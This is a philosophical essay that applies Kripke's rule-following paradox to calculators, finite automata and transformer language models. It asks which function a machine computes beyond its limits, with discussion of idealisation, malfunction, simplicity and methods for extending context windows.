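Here N is a power of ten safely larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. Burgess makes N this large so that no one will ever meet a problem on which multiplying and nultiplying give different answers. He then asks what makes a person or a machine multiply rather than nultiply.

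An N of this size isn't large enough for the complete table of a language model. Common estimates of the number of particles in the observable universe are around 10^80, so N could be 10^100. But this number has only 101 digits, and anyone can ask a chatbot for 10^100 × 3. If a network reads one digit per token and has a window of 1,024 tokens, N has to be about 10^1,024 to guarantee that no row distinguishes multiplication from nultiplication. Such an N is easy to define, so the example still works.

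### What finite automata can compute

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It reads symbols one at a time, and its current state and the symbol it reads determine its next state and what it writes. Burgess reports that Kripke spent considerable time explaining how such machines can add and why they can't multiply. Burgess leaves out the proofs, but there are short ones.

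To add, a machine can read two numbers from the right, one pair of digits at a time, treating missing digits as zeros. It needs only two states, one for a carry of 0 and one for a carry of 1. For 68 + 57 it takes three steps:

| Digits read | Carry before | Total | Digit written | Carry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 7 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 and 5 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

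The digits, written from right to left, give 125. The carry is never more than 1, because the largest total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. The machine can therefore add numbers of any length using instructions with only 2 × 100 = 200 entries.

This finite list determines an infinite function because each entry covers one step, and the machine can repeat these steps for as long as there are digits to read. Each row of a network's complete table instead covers a whole input, so the table contains no steps to repeat.

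A similar machine can multiply by a fixed number. To multiply by 7, for example, it needs to store a carry of at most 6. But no such machine can multiply every pair of numbers. Suppose one with s states could. To compute 10^n × 10^n, it reads n pairs of zeros, then a pair of ones, and after that only zeros. The answer is a 1 followed by 2n zeros, so after the step where it reads the ones, the machine must write n − 1 more zeros and then the 1. Since the remaining input is all zeros, the number of zeros it writes before the 1 depends only on its state after reading the ones. Among any s + 1 different values of n, at least two leave the machine in the same state. It then writes the same number of zeros in both cases, so at least one answer is wrong.

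This proof assumes that the machine starts from the right and writes one digit at each step. The format matters for addition too, because a machine that started from the left couldn't add numbers of every length. For example, the first digit of 4999 + 1 depends on the last pair of digits, and any number of nines could come in between.

Kripke discusses finite automata because brains have limited memory, which makes these machines a realistic comparison. If multiplying means running a program that gives the product of any two numbers, no finite automaton multiplies, and neither do we. A functionalist might instead compare the brain with a Turing machine, a theoretical machine with unlimited memory. According to Burgess, Kripke answers that a Turing machine is really an abstract program, and that any physical object running it has limited memory and will eventually break down. Everything the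 object does then fits nultiplication as well as it fits multiplication.

The impossibility proof uses numbers of every length. If the factors have at most two digits, a finite machine can store all the digits it has read. This takes 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 states, plus a few to write out the rest of the answer. The same design works for any fixed length, although the number of states soon becomes enormous. A network with a context window also has a maximum input length, so the theory of finite automata does not rule out a table that gives the correct product for every multiplication problem in it.

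The theory also gives no reason to prefer multiplication to nultiplication. A finite machine that reads both numbers to the end before it starts to write can compute nultiplication for numbers of every length, but not multiplication. To compute nultiplication, it stores the digits while both numbers are below N and otherwise records only that one of them was too large. It can't compute multiplication because it has finitely many states and can therefore give only finitely many answers.

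### The finite-function reply

The most direct reply is that the network computes only the finite function in its table, which all the continuations share. A function's domain is part of what defines it, so addition and skaddition, which have values for inputs the network can't take, are both the wrong functions. Similarly, a straight stroke on paper is part of infinitely many longer curves, but no one thinks there must be a fact about which of them it really is.

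This reply agrees with how the computer scientist Edward Stabler, an early critic of Kripke, describes Kripke's problem. In *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987), he says it is a problem about functions with an infinite domain. If he is right, the problem doesn't arise when we ascribe only a finite function to a network. Stabler himself argues that physical systems can compute infinite functions, based on what they would do if they kept working normally for long enough.

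Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, uses an example of Stabler's against him. A simple conductor receives a number of voltage pulses and passes on the same number. Stabler says that it computes the identity function, which returns every number unchanged. Ramos-Díaz supposes that the conductor can pass on at most ten pulses, and that it gives no output if it receives more. It might then be computing "quidentity", which returns small numbers unchanged and gives 0 for all others. (He defines small as less than 10, but the conductor does pass on ten pulses, so the limit should be 10 or less.)

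He imagines that people on another planet use quidentity where we use identity. We would call the conductor a very limited identity device, and they would call it an excellent quidentity device. He argues that the physical facts fit both descriptions equally well. But nothing can follow both rules, because they require different outputs for eleven pulses. He concludes that physical facts alone never determine which mathematical rule an object follows.

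A defender of the finite-function reply can accept much of this, including Ramos-Díaz's point that the conductor, considered by itself, implements neither rule. The defender adds that it does compute the function that pairs each number from 1 to 10 with itself. Identity and quidentity both contain these ten pairs, so they are the same function when restricted to these inputs. Ramos-Díaz notes that his argument would also work with a finite function too large for any physical system to get through in the lifetime of the universe. But such a function still has inputs that the conductor can't handle, so the same reply applies.

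Unlike a language model, the conductor can receive an input beyond its limit of ten pulses. When someone sends it eleven, it emits none. If we count this as a row with the output 0, the table fits quidentity and conflicts with identity. A conductor that couldn't receive more than ten pulses would be a closer parallel to a context window.

The reply is more convincing for machines than for Kripke's speaker. When she learned to add, she learned a rule that she takes to apply to all numbers, including those too large for her to add. It would be odd to say that by "plus" she means a function that stops at the largest number she can handle. But a calculator can serve its purpose without having a function for sums that no one can enter.

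### Whether a calculator adds

One objection to the reply is that it implies no calculator computes addition. A calculator with an eight-digit display accepts 10^16 pairs of whole numbers, while addition covers infinitely many. Ramos-Díaz notes that all physical devices are very limited compared with infinite functions. Yet we are surely more certain that calculators add than of any theory about what it takes to compute a function.

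The defender can answer that "it adds" may mean only "its table is part of addition". If f is the calculator's function and D is its set of inputs, this means that

f(x, y) = x + y for every pair (x, y) in D.

A calculator can meet this condition without doing anything infinite, so the ordinary statement is true.

The calculator displays an error for 99,999,999 + 1 because the answer has nine digits. The same happens for about half of the 10^16 pairs, so under this paraphrase the defender has to restrict D to pairs whose sum fits on the display. She also has to accept that a very small table can be part of several familiar functions. For example, a machine that accepts only 2 and 2 and always returns 4 both adds and multiplies in this sense.

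Multiplication conflicts with almost every row of a real calculator's table, but skaddition with a high enough limit conflicts with none. If "it skadds" means "its table is part of skaddition", the calculator both adds and skadds. Both can be true because the same set of pairs can be part of two larger sets. But the defender can no longer say that the calculator adds and doesn't skadd. I think few users would miss that claim, because addition and skaddition give the same answer for every sum they can enter.

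### Machines with different amounts of memory

Two calculators could run the same program, one with room for eight digits and the other for twelve. The second accepts 10^24 pairs of numbers, more than the first, so according to the finite-function reply they compute different functions. On this view, giving a calculator more memory would also change which function it computes. An engineer would find this description strange and say that both machines do the same thing, but one can handle longer numbers.

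The defender can accept that the functions differ, which a user can easily confirm because only one of the calculators accepts 123,456,789. The two machines share a procedure, such as adding digit by digit and carrying a one, even though their tables differ. This is the reverse of the case in which two networks have the same table but use different procedures. The engineer's description is correct if "the same thing" refers to the procedure.

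An eight-digit calculator's input-output table is part of the table of an ordinary twelve-digit calculator. It is also part of the table of an odd twelve-digit calculator that gives 5 whenever one of the numbers entered has more than eight digits. The tables alone therefore don't justify calling the small calculator a smaller version of the ordinary machine rather than of the odd one. To justify that, we have to compare the machines' programs. The odd machine's program might, for example, contain an extra instruction to check the length of the numbers.

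### What "it adds" explains

A shopkeeper who knows her calculator adds can predict its answer to a sum she has never tried. She can also explain why the total stays the same when she enters two prices in the opposite order. A list of 10^16 pairs doesn't seem to account for either, so the finite-function reply may lose the generality that makes "it adds" useful.

The defender answers that "its table is part of addition" is also a general statement. It covers all the rows with one short rule and gives the shopkeeper the same predictions. It also explains why the order of the prices doesn't matter, since x + y = y + x for all numbers, including those the calculator accepts. To learn how the calculator produces its answers, the shopkeeper would need a description of its circuits, and calling its function infinite wouldn't provide one.

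But "its table is part of skaddition" gives the same predictions, so the defender should say why addition is the better description. The obvious reason is that addition is simpler. The philosopher David Lewis made a related point, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about what a speaker intends. He held that some properties are more natural than others, whatever people think of them, and that quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition has two cases and addition's has one. The undated paper *A Critique of Kripke’s Finitude Argument* also relies on simplicity. It proposes that a speaker means addition if she is disposed to give the right sum for all numbers she can in principle grasp, and addition is the simplest function that fits those answers.

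Both proposals have difficulties. According to Burgess, Kripke objects that no one has worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that a human measure would itself need interpreting, which could bring back the sceptic's problem. Lewis's naturalness isn't a human measure, but the philosopher Paul Boghossian sees no obvious notion of it that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. The toy table presents another problem, because adding all the tokens and adding the last two seem about equally simple.

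The finite-function reply relies much less on simplicity. Lewis and the undated paper use naturalness or simplicity to settle what someone means, whereas the defender can use simplicity just to choose a convenient description of a function the table has already settled. Two people who measure simplicity differently may describe the same table in different words without disagreeing about any of its rows.

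The reply does leave out what a device would output if it had more capacity. For example, an engineer may say that an eight-digit calculator would have answered 99,999,999 + 1 with 100,000,000 if its display and memory had room for one more digit. This doesn't follow from the statement that the calculator's table is part of addition, because that statement is equally true of a calculator that would have answered 5 with the extra digit.

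## What a machine would compute without its limits

The engineer who says what an eight-digit calculator would have answered with room for a ninth digit is relying on an idealisation. This is a description of what a machine would do without some of its actual limits, such as bounded memory, rounding or breakdown. If claims like hers are true, they might pick out one continuation where the table leaves many. The argument would go like this:

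1. A machine computes the function that it would compute if it had unlimited memory and never broke down.
2. For every input, there is a fact about what the machine would then output.
3. Those outputs match only one continuation of its table.

Therefore the machine computes that continuation.

(The calculator's table again has to leave out sums that don't fit on the display, because the idealised calculator gives numbers where the real one shows an error.)

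Premise 3 adds little to premise 2. Any two continuations differ on some input, and the machine's output for that input can match at most one of them. A defender of the finite-function reply rejects premise 1 because, on her view, the calculator's function is defined only for the inputs it can take. She can still accept premise 2 as a claim about what the device would do. Kripke objects to premise 2 because he doubts that we can say which conditions are ideal without first choosing a function.

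### Malfunction relative to a program

In his 1984 lecture, Kripke considers the reply that a machine multiplies if it would give the product whenever nothing went wrong. Kripke answers that a machine is a physical object, but "malfunctioning" isn't a physical property. A machine malfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, and about four hundred years ago physicists stopped explaining objects by what they are supposed to do. Burgess regards this answer as the most crucial point in the whole discussion.

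The word "function" can mean either what a thing does or what it is for, and the two are easy to confuse. In Burgess's example, an artificial heart is for pumping blood because its inventor designed it to do that. A heart that evolved by natural selection also pumps blood, but nobody intended it to.

Burgess therefore replaces "this machine is malfunctioning" with "this machine is malfunctioning if we consider it as an implementation of program T". The longer phrase may well express a physical property, but we can't use it until we know which program T is.

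Suppose someone finds a calculator that gives the following answers.

| Sum entered | Output | Addition | Addition without carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 34 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 19 + 19 | 28 | 38 | 28 |
| 68 + 57 | 15 | 125 | 15 |

When she opens the calculator, she finds a loose wire that would carry the ones if it were attached. Described as an adder, the calculator malfunctions whenever there is a one to carry. It can also be described as a device for adding without carrying, which someone might want for encoding messages. On that description it works perfectly, and attaching the wire would break it. The wire is in the same place on both descriptions, but the answer the calculator would give to 19 + 19 without any malfunction is 38 on the first and 28 on the second.

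We rarely notice this because calculators have designers who can tell us what they intended. Kripke asks us to imagine a machine that fell from the sky, with no designer to consult. Burgess thinks our brains are in the same position. Even if a god had designed them, we would need a revelation to find out which program they were meant to run.

In *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, the philosopher Jeff Buechner (2011) describes the problem as circular. To find out which function a machine computes, we have to idealise its behaviour by setting breakdowns aside, but to know which events are breakdowns, we have to know which function it computes.

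Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, extends Kripke's argument against a theory of the mind to all physical computers. He concludes that unless someone solves the problem, we may never know what computers are. In his simplified version, each step in a machine's operation can be normal or a breakdown, depending on which function we take the machine to be computing. Each step therefore doubles the number of possible paths, so ten steps give 2^10, or 1,024, paths. Buechner also separates weak scepticism, which allows that some source of evidence could settle the matter, from strong scepticism, which allows none. He argues that the problem for computers isn't just the weak kind. But even strong scepticism in his sense is about evidence, so anyone who claims indeterminacy must also show that there is no fact for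 the evidence to reveal.

A neural network is much better documented than a machine that fell from the sky, because engineers have its weights and code. If a chip's output conflicts with these, they can call it a fault relative to that code. They still need a reason to judge the chip by that code rather than another, but having loaded it onto the chip seems a good reason.

Imagining a machine that never malfunctions doesn't remove the limits written into its program. A calculator's program may contain an instruction to show an error if the answer has nine digits. When the calculator shows the error, it is following its program correctly, so the error would remain. To get 100,000,000, an engineer has to delete the instruction. This requires her to decide which instructions belong to the function and which only deal with a lack of space, and the program may not mark the difference.

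### Normal conditions and laws with exceptions

Stabler thinks we can avoid the circle by appealing to what a system would do if it kept working normally. In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, he argues that the standard account of computing a function needs only a very minor and natural elaboration.

We could define "normally" without mentioning a function by listing physical conditions, such as a range of temperatures, a minimum battery voltage and the position of every wire. But we could write more than one such list. If the list says a certain wire is attached, the calculator adds under those conditions, and if it says the wire is loose, the calculator adds without carrying. We can work out from physics what happens in each case, but not which case is normal.

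The philosopher Andrea Guardo has raised the same difficulty for theories about people. Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, explains that a speaker may answer 125 to 68 + 57 when she is sober and something else when she is drunk. Someone who says her dispositions determine what she means has to explain why the sober ones count, without assuming the sober answers are right. One possible explanation is that human minds evolved mostly in sober conditions, but a machine that fell from the sky may have no comparable history.

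Stabler can avoid part of this difficulty when choosing a continuation. A calculator with a loose wire has a different table from one with the wire attached, so writing out the table already settles which condition the wire is in. Stabler only needs to suppose that the same conditions last longer. This works well for a device limited only by time, such as his conductor, which passes on voltage pulses one after another. But an eight-digit calculator that works normally forever still has only eight digits. To remove a limit on the size of inputs, we have to change the machine, and "working normally" doesn't describe that change.

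The philosopher Jerry Fodor appeals to laws that hold other things being equal. Sprevak (2008), in *Kripke's paradox and the Church-Turing thesis*, summarises Fodor's view that the meaning of a word such as "cow" depends on a lawlike relation between the property of being a cow and people's use of the word. Similarly, it might be a law that a calculator gives the sum of any two numbers, other things being equal. Scientists often use laws that hold exactly only in conditions that never occur. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up no space, and scientists can use it without describing a world with such molecules. So perhaps we can use the law about calculators without describing a calculator with unlimited memory.

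According to Berg, Kripke replies that such proposals assume what they should explain. Under ideal conditions, a speaker who means addition gives the sum, while one who means quaddition gives 5 for large numbers. The phrase "other things being equal" therefore fits either law.

The comparison with gases is also incomplete, because physicists have a theory of molecules and so know what the ideal gas law ignores and roughly how much difference it makes. The equivalent for a calculator would be an account of its circuits. With only the table, "it adds, other things being equal" and "it skadds, other things being equal" are equally supported. Sprevak also questions Fodor's view because a law connecting a word with a property requires the property to exist, and there may not be one for every meaningful word.

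### Column addition, one step at a time

Jared Warren, in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020), builds an unlimited disposition from simple ones that a person exercises repeatedly. Someone who adds in columns needs only to be disposed to write the right digit and carry the right number for each pair of digits. A calculator that adds in this way would handle 99,999,999 + 1 as follows:

| Column | Digits read | Carry before | Digit written | Carry after |
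|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 8 | 9 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 100,000,000. The ninth column is outside the calculator's range, but the calculator already performs the step it requires in 68 + 57, when it has no digits left to add and writes the carried 1. A sum with a million digits takes about a million steps, each as easy as those in a short sum.

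Lawson (2025) argues in *Kripkenstein's Monster* that a rule for addition needs only a process that can keep going to reach any new case. He is replying to Kripke, who seems to think that such a rule would have to fit infinitely many answers into a finite mind.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn defended a similar idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a fragile glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before anyone got it there. In the same way, a speaker might be disposed to give sums she won't live long enough to work out. Boghossian objects that the glass would be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas the speaker might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't mean she has the potential to become world champion.

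Whether a machine has to be rebuilt to handle longer numbers depends on where it stores the digits. A machine that reads them from one paper tape and writes the answer on another needs only longer tapes, but a calculator that stores all its digits internally has to be rebuilt.

Some philosophers treat the speaker's limits as interference. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, because the foam only keeps it from breaking. A short life or a small memory might likewise keep a speaker from showing her disposition to add. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, reject this comparison because at least some of these limits, unlike the foam, are relatively permanent and belong to the speaker herself. By this test, a short tape only interferes with an adding machine, but an internal limit of eight digits belongs to the machine itself.

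Kripke's sceptic can also raise his doubt about the individual steps. Perhaps the machine with the tapes is disposed to carry as usual up to column 10^30 and never after that. At a billion columns a second, the machine would take over 2,000 times the age of the universe to reach that column.

While the machine is adding, its state records only the carry, not which column it has reached. So if it is in the same state and reads the same digits in column 5 and column 10^30, the same physical laws produce the same result in both.

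But the parts of any real machine wear out, so at some point it stops carrying. We call this a breakdown, while the sceptic says that the machine was computing a function that differs from addition there. To answer him, we need a reason to leave out the wear but keep the carrying. We can't just say that wear isn't part of the machine's program, because that assumes we already know the program. The reason might be that one short list of 200 entries explains what happens in every column until the parts fail, whereas the failure is explained by corrosion and heat, not by the digits. This seems a sensible way to divide up what the machine does, but it relies on preferring the simplest explanation and on facts about the machine's parts.

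Warren also has to explain mistakes. Berg quotes his example of someone who forgets to carry the 1 in the seventeenth step of a sum. Warren calls this a mistake because she has a stable disposition to carry it in normal situations, that is, when nothing interferes with her thinking. Her disposition is stable if the share of different answers approaches zero as she makes more attempts.

Berg replies with a function that depends on time. On this hypothesis, a speaker who repeatedly works out 68 + 57 means quaddition on her prime-numbered attempts and addition on the rest. If she always answers 125, she is wrong on 25 of the first 100 attempts, 168 of the first 1,000 and 78,498 of the first million. The share of wrong answers falls from 25% to under 8% and approaches zero, so her answers are as stable as Warren requires on this hypothesis too. A network with fixed weights has no direct counterpart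 to this example, because the number of earlier runs isn't part of its input, but it does have one to the version with columns, because the length of a sum depends on the input.

Berg's other objection applies more widely. Warren admits that speakers may make some errors even in normal situations. Berg asks what standard makes those answers errors if dispositions in normal situations determine what a speaker means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that someone who reliably gives sums might mean addition and be right, or mean another function and be wrong each time.

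### Simplicity and natural properties

If we choose addition because it is simpler than its rivals, we have to say who measures the simplicity. Suppose a community has no word for "plus" but learns "quus" in childhood, along with another basic word, "quint":

x quint y = 5, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quint y = x + y, otherwise.

We need two cases to define quus or quint, but this community needs two cases to define plus, because plus agrees with quus when both numbers are below 57 and with quint otherwise. If the simpler function is the one with fewer cases in its definition, they will say quus is simpler than plus.

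Measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program that computes a function doesn't solve this. Switching to another programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be larger than the difference in length between the shortest programs for plus and quus. We might avoid a human measure by counting instructions in the machine's own instruction set, but we can't find out from its table what those instructions are.

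Lewis's proposal is meant to avoid depending on a community or a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him defending what he calls the naive answer, that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big. On this answer, the speaker intends addition because nothing in her amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases. But Lewis thinks the answer needs support from a theory of properties that explains why cases of adding resemble each other more than cases of quadding do. Unlike having unit charge, adding isn't perfectly natural in his sense, but he thinks it is more natural than quadding, even in the community that grew up with quus.

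Burgess compares the idea to cutting a diamond. The cutter lightly taps one small spot, and the crystal splits along one of its own planes, far beyond where she tapped. Our answers to small sums would be the taps, and addition would be the plane. Burgess admits that he can respond only with an "incredulous stare" and asks whether Kripke has anything more substantial. That response gives no argument against Lewis, but the comparison doesn't show that functions on numbers have anything like planes, so it isn't evidence for him either.

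Lewis uses naturalness to decide what a speaker intends. A common objection is that if what we mean by "plus" depends on which functions are most natural, it is hard to explain how we normally know what we mean without working it out. This objection doesn't apply to a calculator, which has no such knowledge to explain. But a calculator also has no intentions, so to apply Lewis's idea to it, we would have to add that a machine computes the most natural function that fits its outputs. Someone who prefers the finite function has no reason to accept that addition.

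### From a few instructions to every program

A partial solution to Kripke's problem might cover names such as "Cicero", or words that matter in our evolutionary history, such as "milk" and "danger", without covering "plus". Sprevak asks how someone with such a solution could extend it to the rest of language, but he doesn't try to solve Kripke's problem itself.

One reply to Kripke's sceptic is that a speaker means addition if she follows an algorithm for it, such as counting marbles. The sceptic then questions what she means by "count", but Sprevak points out that the sceptic has nothing left to question if the meaning of every word in the algorithm is already settled.

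At this point he uses the Church–Turing thesis. In his version, any function that is computable at all is computable by algorithms with only a few basic terms. So the few settled terms are enough, as long as they can describe a universal machine, which can compute anything that any other computer can. This requires very little, and one universal programming language has a single instruction. With three instructions, "add one", "subtract one" and "jump if zero", we can write a program for x + y:

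1. If y is zero, stop and give x as the answer.
2. Subtract one from y.
3. Add one to x.
4. Go back to the first step.

If x is 68 and y is 57, the program goes through the steps 57 times and stops with x at 125. So if it is settled that these instructions apply to all numbers in the usual way, it is also settled that the program computes addition and not quaddition.

Sprevak assumes that a computer could, in principle, apply every word of a language correctly. He finds this plausible but doesn't claim to prove it. He also says that we would have to find out by observation which algorithms people follow. Both points are easier to settle for a digital computer, because we can read the program it runs.

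However, the basic instructions of real chips have limits too. If a chip stores a number in 32 bits, the largest whole number it can store is usually 4,294,967,295, and adding one to it gives 0. We can describe the instruction as "add one", which fails at this number, or as "add one modulo 2^32", which never fails. A programmer can handle larger numbers by splitting them into pieces, but that takes more memory, and a universal machine needs an unlimited amount. So Sprevak's method could extend an idealisation from a few instructions to every program, but it can't supply the idealisation for those instructions.

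### What each answer needs beyond the table

Only simplicity and Lewis's naturalness could select a continuation from the table alone, because they rank functions rather than machines. The other answers require facts about how the machine works. Stabler's answer depends on the machine's physical states and the laws they follow, Fodor's on what interferes with it, Warren's on the simple steps from which it builds an output, and Sprevak's on its program.

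Two machines with the same input-output table might compute different functions if their limits were removed. Working out what a machine would compute without its limits usually means extending the method it uses to produce outputs, and the table doesn't record that method.

Consider four calculators that give the same answers to all sums of up to eight digits.

| How the calculator works | What happens with a ninth digit |
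|---|---|
| It looks up each answer in a stored list | The list has no answer until someone adds one |
| It uses one circuit for every column in turn | The same circuit handles the ninth column |
| It has eight circuits, one for each column | Someone has to build a ninth circuit and choose what it does |
| It uses one circuit in turn, but first checks the length and gives 5 for numbers of more than eight digits | It gives 5 |

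The engineer's claim about 99,999,999 + 1 is most convincing for the second calculator. For the third, she would probably copy one of the other eight circuits. That is natural, but her choice doesn't establish what the calculator would have done. For the first calculator, premise 2 seems to be false.

The toy table with the tokens a, b and c shows why it is risky to choose a function by simplicity or naturalness alone. One network might produce the table's rows by keeping a running total of the tokens, and another by adding only the last two, so they would give different outputs for "b b b" if we lengthened the window. Someone who ranks the functions that fit the table has to choose the same function for both networks, so she will be wrong about what at least one of them would do.

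## Running a transformer past its context window

A language model's input-output table fits many functions that differ on inputs longer than its context window. The model's weights and code might determine which of them it computes, as a calculator's circuit determines how to add longer numbers if it handles the digits one column at a time. An engineer could test this by trying to run the network on more tokens than the window allows. The result depends largely on how the network represents token order.

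### How a transformer represents order

In the attention step, the network scores the vector for one token against the vectors for the others, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the vectors. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so attention alone ignores word order. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, prove that if nothing is added to represent order, the output of the transformer they study depends only on the proportion of each token in the input. It gives the same output for "a b", "b a" and "a a b b", because doubling every token leaves the averages unchanged. Such a transformer can tell whether a text has more a's than b's, but not whether the number of a's is even.

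In most language models, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, which provides some information about order. These models usually also have a position encoding, which represents each token's position. Pérez and colleagues define it as a function that assigns a vector to every whole number. The network adds the vector for a token's position to the token's own vector.

GPT-2 has one learned vector for each of the 1,024 positions in its window, so it has none for position 1,025. A program that looks for one might stop with an error or use the last vector again, depending on the software library rather than the weights.

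An engineer could add a vector for position 1,025. Any numbers she chooses give a continuation that matches the original model on shorter inputs, because those inputs never use the new vector. She could copy the vector for position 1,024 or position 1, or train a new one on longer texts. GPT-2 is therefore like the calculator with eight circuits, where someone has to build the ninth and choose what it does.

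### Rotary positions

Many newer models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, use rotary positions, which have no list to run out of. Before the network compares two tokens, it rotates their vectors by angles proportional to their positions. Take just two numbers from each vector and treat them as a point on a plane. The network rotates the point for the token at position m by the angle m·θ, where θ is a fixed number, and the point for the token at position n by n·θ. The angle between the two points changes by

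(m − n)·θ,

so the comparison depends on how far apart the tokens are. A real network splits each vector into many such pairs of numbers and gives each pair its own θ, so some pairs turn quickly and others slowly.

The formula gives an angle for position 1,025 or position 10 million just as it does for position 5, so developers, not the weights, set the context window. They usually base it on the lengths they used in training, and the software around the network enforces it. Without that check, the code would produce an output for any input that fits in the computer's memory. Someone who counts anything the network can process as an input could say that the table should have included these longer inputs. But memory is also limited, so the same question arises for inputs too long to fit in it.

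The unchanged formula of a rotary network gives one continuation past the context window, but the weights and code may not select that continuation over others. Models often do badly when they run this way, because the slow pairs reach angles that never occurred in training, so engineers who want a longer window change the formula.

### Scaling the positions

The simplest change is to divide every position by a fixed number. If the window is 1,000 tokens, dividing by 2 lets an input of 2,000 tokens use the same range of angles as before. But dividing by 2 also halves the angles for short inputs, which changes the outputs in the original table.

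Dynamic scaling divides the positions only if the input is longer than the original window. Let N be the length of the input and L the original window. The angle is then

(m − n)·θ / max(1, N/L),

where max(1, N/L) is the larger of the two numbers. For inputs that fit in the window, this is 1, so nothing changes. Suppose L is 1,000 and θ is 0.001 radians (a full turn is about 6.28). For two tokens that are 600 positions apart, the angles are as follows:

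| Length of input | Original formula | Always divide by 2 | Dynamic scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1,500 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The original formula and dynamic scaling agree on every input of up to 1,000 tokens. Two networks with the same weights, one scaled and one not, therefore share the whole original table and differ beyond it. There are infinitely many such formulas, since we could replace N/L with (N/L)^c for any positive number c. (Versions in use often scale the slow pairs more than the fast ones, but they leave short inputs alone in the same way.)

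Dynamic scaling has the same form as quus, with one rule up to a limit and another beyond it. Someone who prefers functions with fewer cases would say that the network really computes the unscaled continuation. She may be right, since a network can compute a function that nobody wants. But engineers use dynamic scaling because they expect better answers to long inputs, so people who talk about running the model on longer texts don't always mean the simplest continuation.

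Whether the weights and code determine a continuation depends on what we count as code. The scaling rule is often a single setting in a file that comes with the weights. If we count that setting as part of the network, the continuation is definite. Otherwise, two engineers can download the same weights, choose different settings and get different continuations. We could use the setting in the developer's published file, but the developer could have changed it without changing any row of the table.

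### Truncation and sliding windows

Many programs never give the network more tokens than its window allows. If a conversation gets too long, they truncate it, which means that they leave out some of the tokens. For example, the toy network with the tokens a, b and c has a window of two, so a program has to drop one token from "c a b":

| Tokens kept | Row used | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The last two | a b | b |
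| The first two | c a | c |
| The first and the last | c b | a |

Each of the three rules gives a continuation using only rows already in the table. Anyone who knows the rule needs only the table to work out the output for an input of any length, as with Zekri and colleagues' Markov chain, which keeps the last tokens.

A sliding window instead lets each token attend only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens in each layer. If that number is at least as large as the original context window, short inputs give the same outputs as before, so this is also a continuation. It can differ from truncation because information can travel beyond the sliding window over several layers. Suppose the network has two layers and each token can attend to itself and the one before it. For "c a b", the first layer can mix information about c into the vector for a, and the second can mix that vector into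 the one for b. The c can therefore affect the output, whereas a program that keeps only the last two tokens discards it.

Whether a network attends to all tokens or only nearby ones also affects which patterns it can recognise in inputs of unlimited length. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) shows that unrestricted attention, local attention and a mixture of the two correspond to different systems of logic when numerical precision is fixed.

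### Theorems and numerical precision

Many theorems about what transformers can compute cover inputs of every length, so they also depend on an idealisation. One of its most important parts is the assumption about numerical precision, for which researchers commonly choose one of three options.

- At fixed precision, there are finitely many numbers, and every calculation rounds its result to one of them. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) requires these numbers and rounding rules to be the same for every input length.
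- At logarithmic precision, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length. Counting to about 1,000 takes 10 bits, and counting to about a million takes 20.
- At unlimited precision, the network stores and calculates every number exactly.

Precision matters because attention divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens. If a token attends equally to n others, each gets a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero at fixed precision once n is large enough. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers with a constant number of bits of precision therefore cannot attend evenly to inputs of growing length.

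Pérez and colleagues prove that transformers with unlimited precision are Turing complete, which means that for every Turing machine there is a transformer that does the same computation. Their transformer produces one vector for each step of the machine, containing the machine's state and the symbol it is reading. To get the symbol in the next tape cell, the transformer uses attention to find the last step at which the machine visited that cell, and copies the symbol the machine wrote at that step. The proof needs unlimited precision mainly to store and use the position encodings.

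This proof fails at fixed precision. The position encoding then has only finitely many values, so adding it has the same effect as enlarging the vocabulary. The token "a" combined with one value acts like a different token from "a" combined with another. The result about proportions applies to this larger vocabulary, and Pérez and colleagues conclude that their transformer is no longer Turing complete.

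*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) identifies exactly which patterns a fixed-precision transformer can recognise if it has no position encoding and each token draws only on earlier ones. These are the patterns that a finite automaton can recognise without ever returning to a state it has left. Such a transformer can recognise whether a text begins with b, which the first letter settles, but not whether it ends with b, because the automaton has to change its answer back and forth as it reads.

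Li and Cotterell trained small transformers on strings of up to 40 letters and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. At least one training run reached 100% accuracy on each of the five patterns that the theorem allows, but no run did on any of the patterns that it excludes. The best runs reached 64.8% on "ends with b" and 52.1% on "contains an even number of b's", where guessing would give about 50%. The LSTM, an older type of network, reached 100% on every pattern in its best run.

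This is consistent with the theorem but doesn't follow from it. With enough states, an automaton that never returns to a state can recognise any pattern in strings of at most 500 letters, because it can use a new state for every possible beginning of a string. Li and Cotterell also note that the strings were short enough for attention to cover all earlier letters without any letter's share rounding to zero. The failures therefore reflect what these networks learned in training, not just what fixed precision allows.

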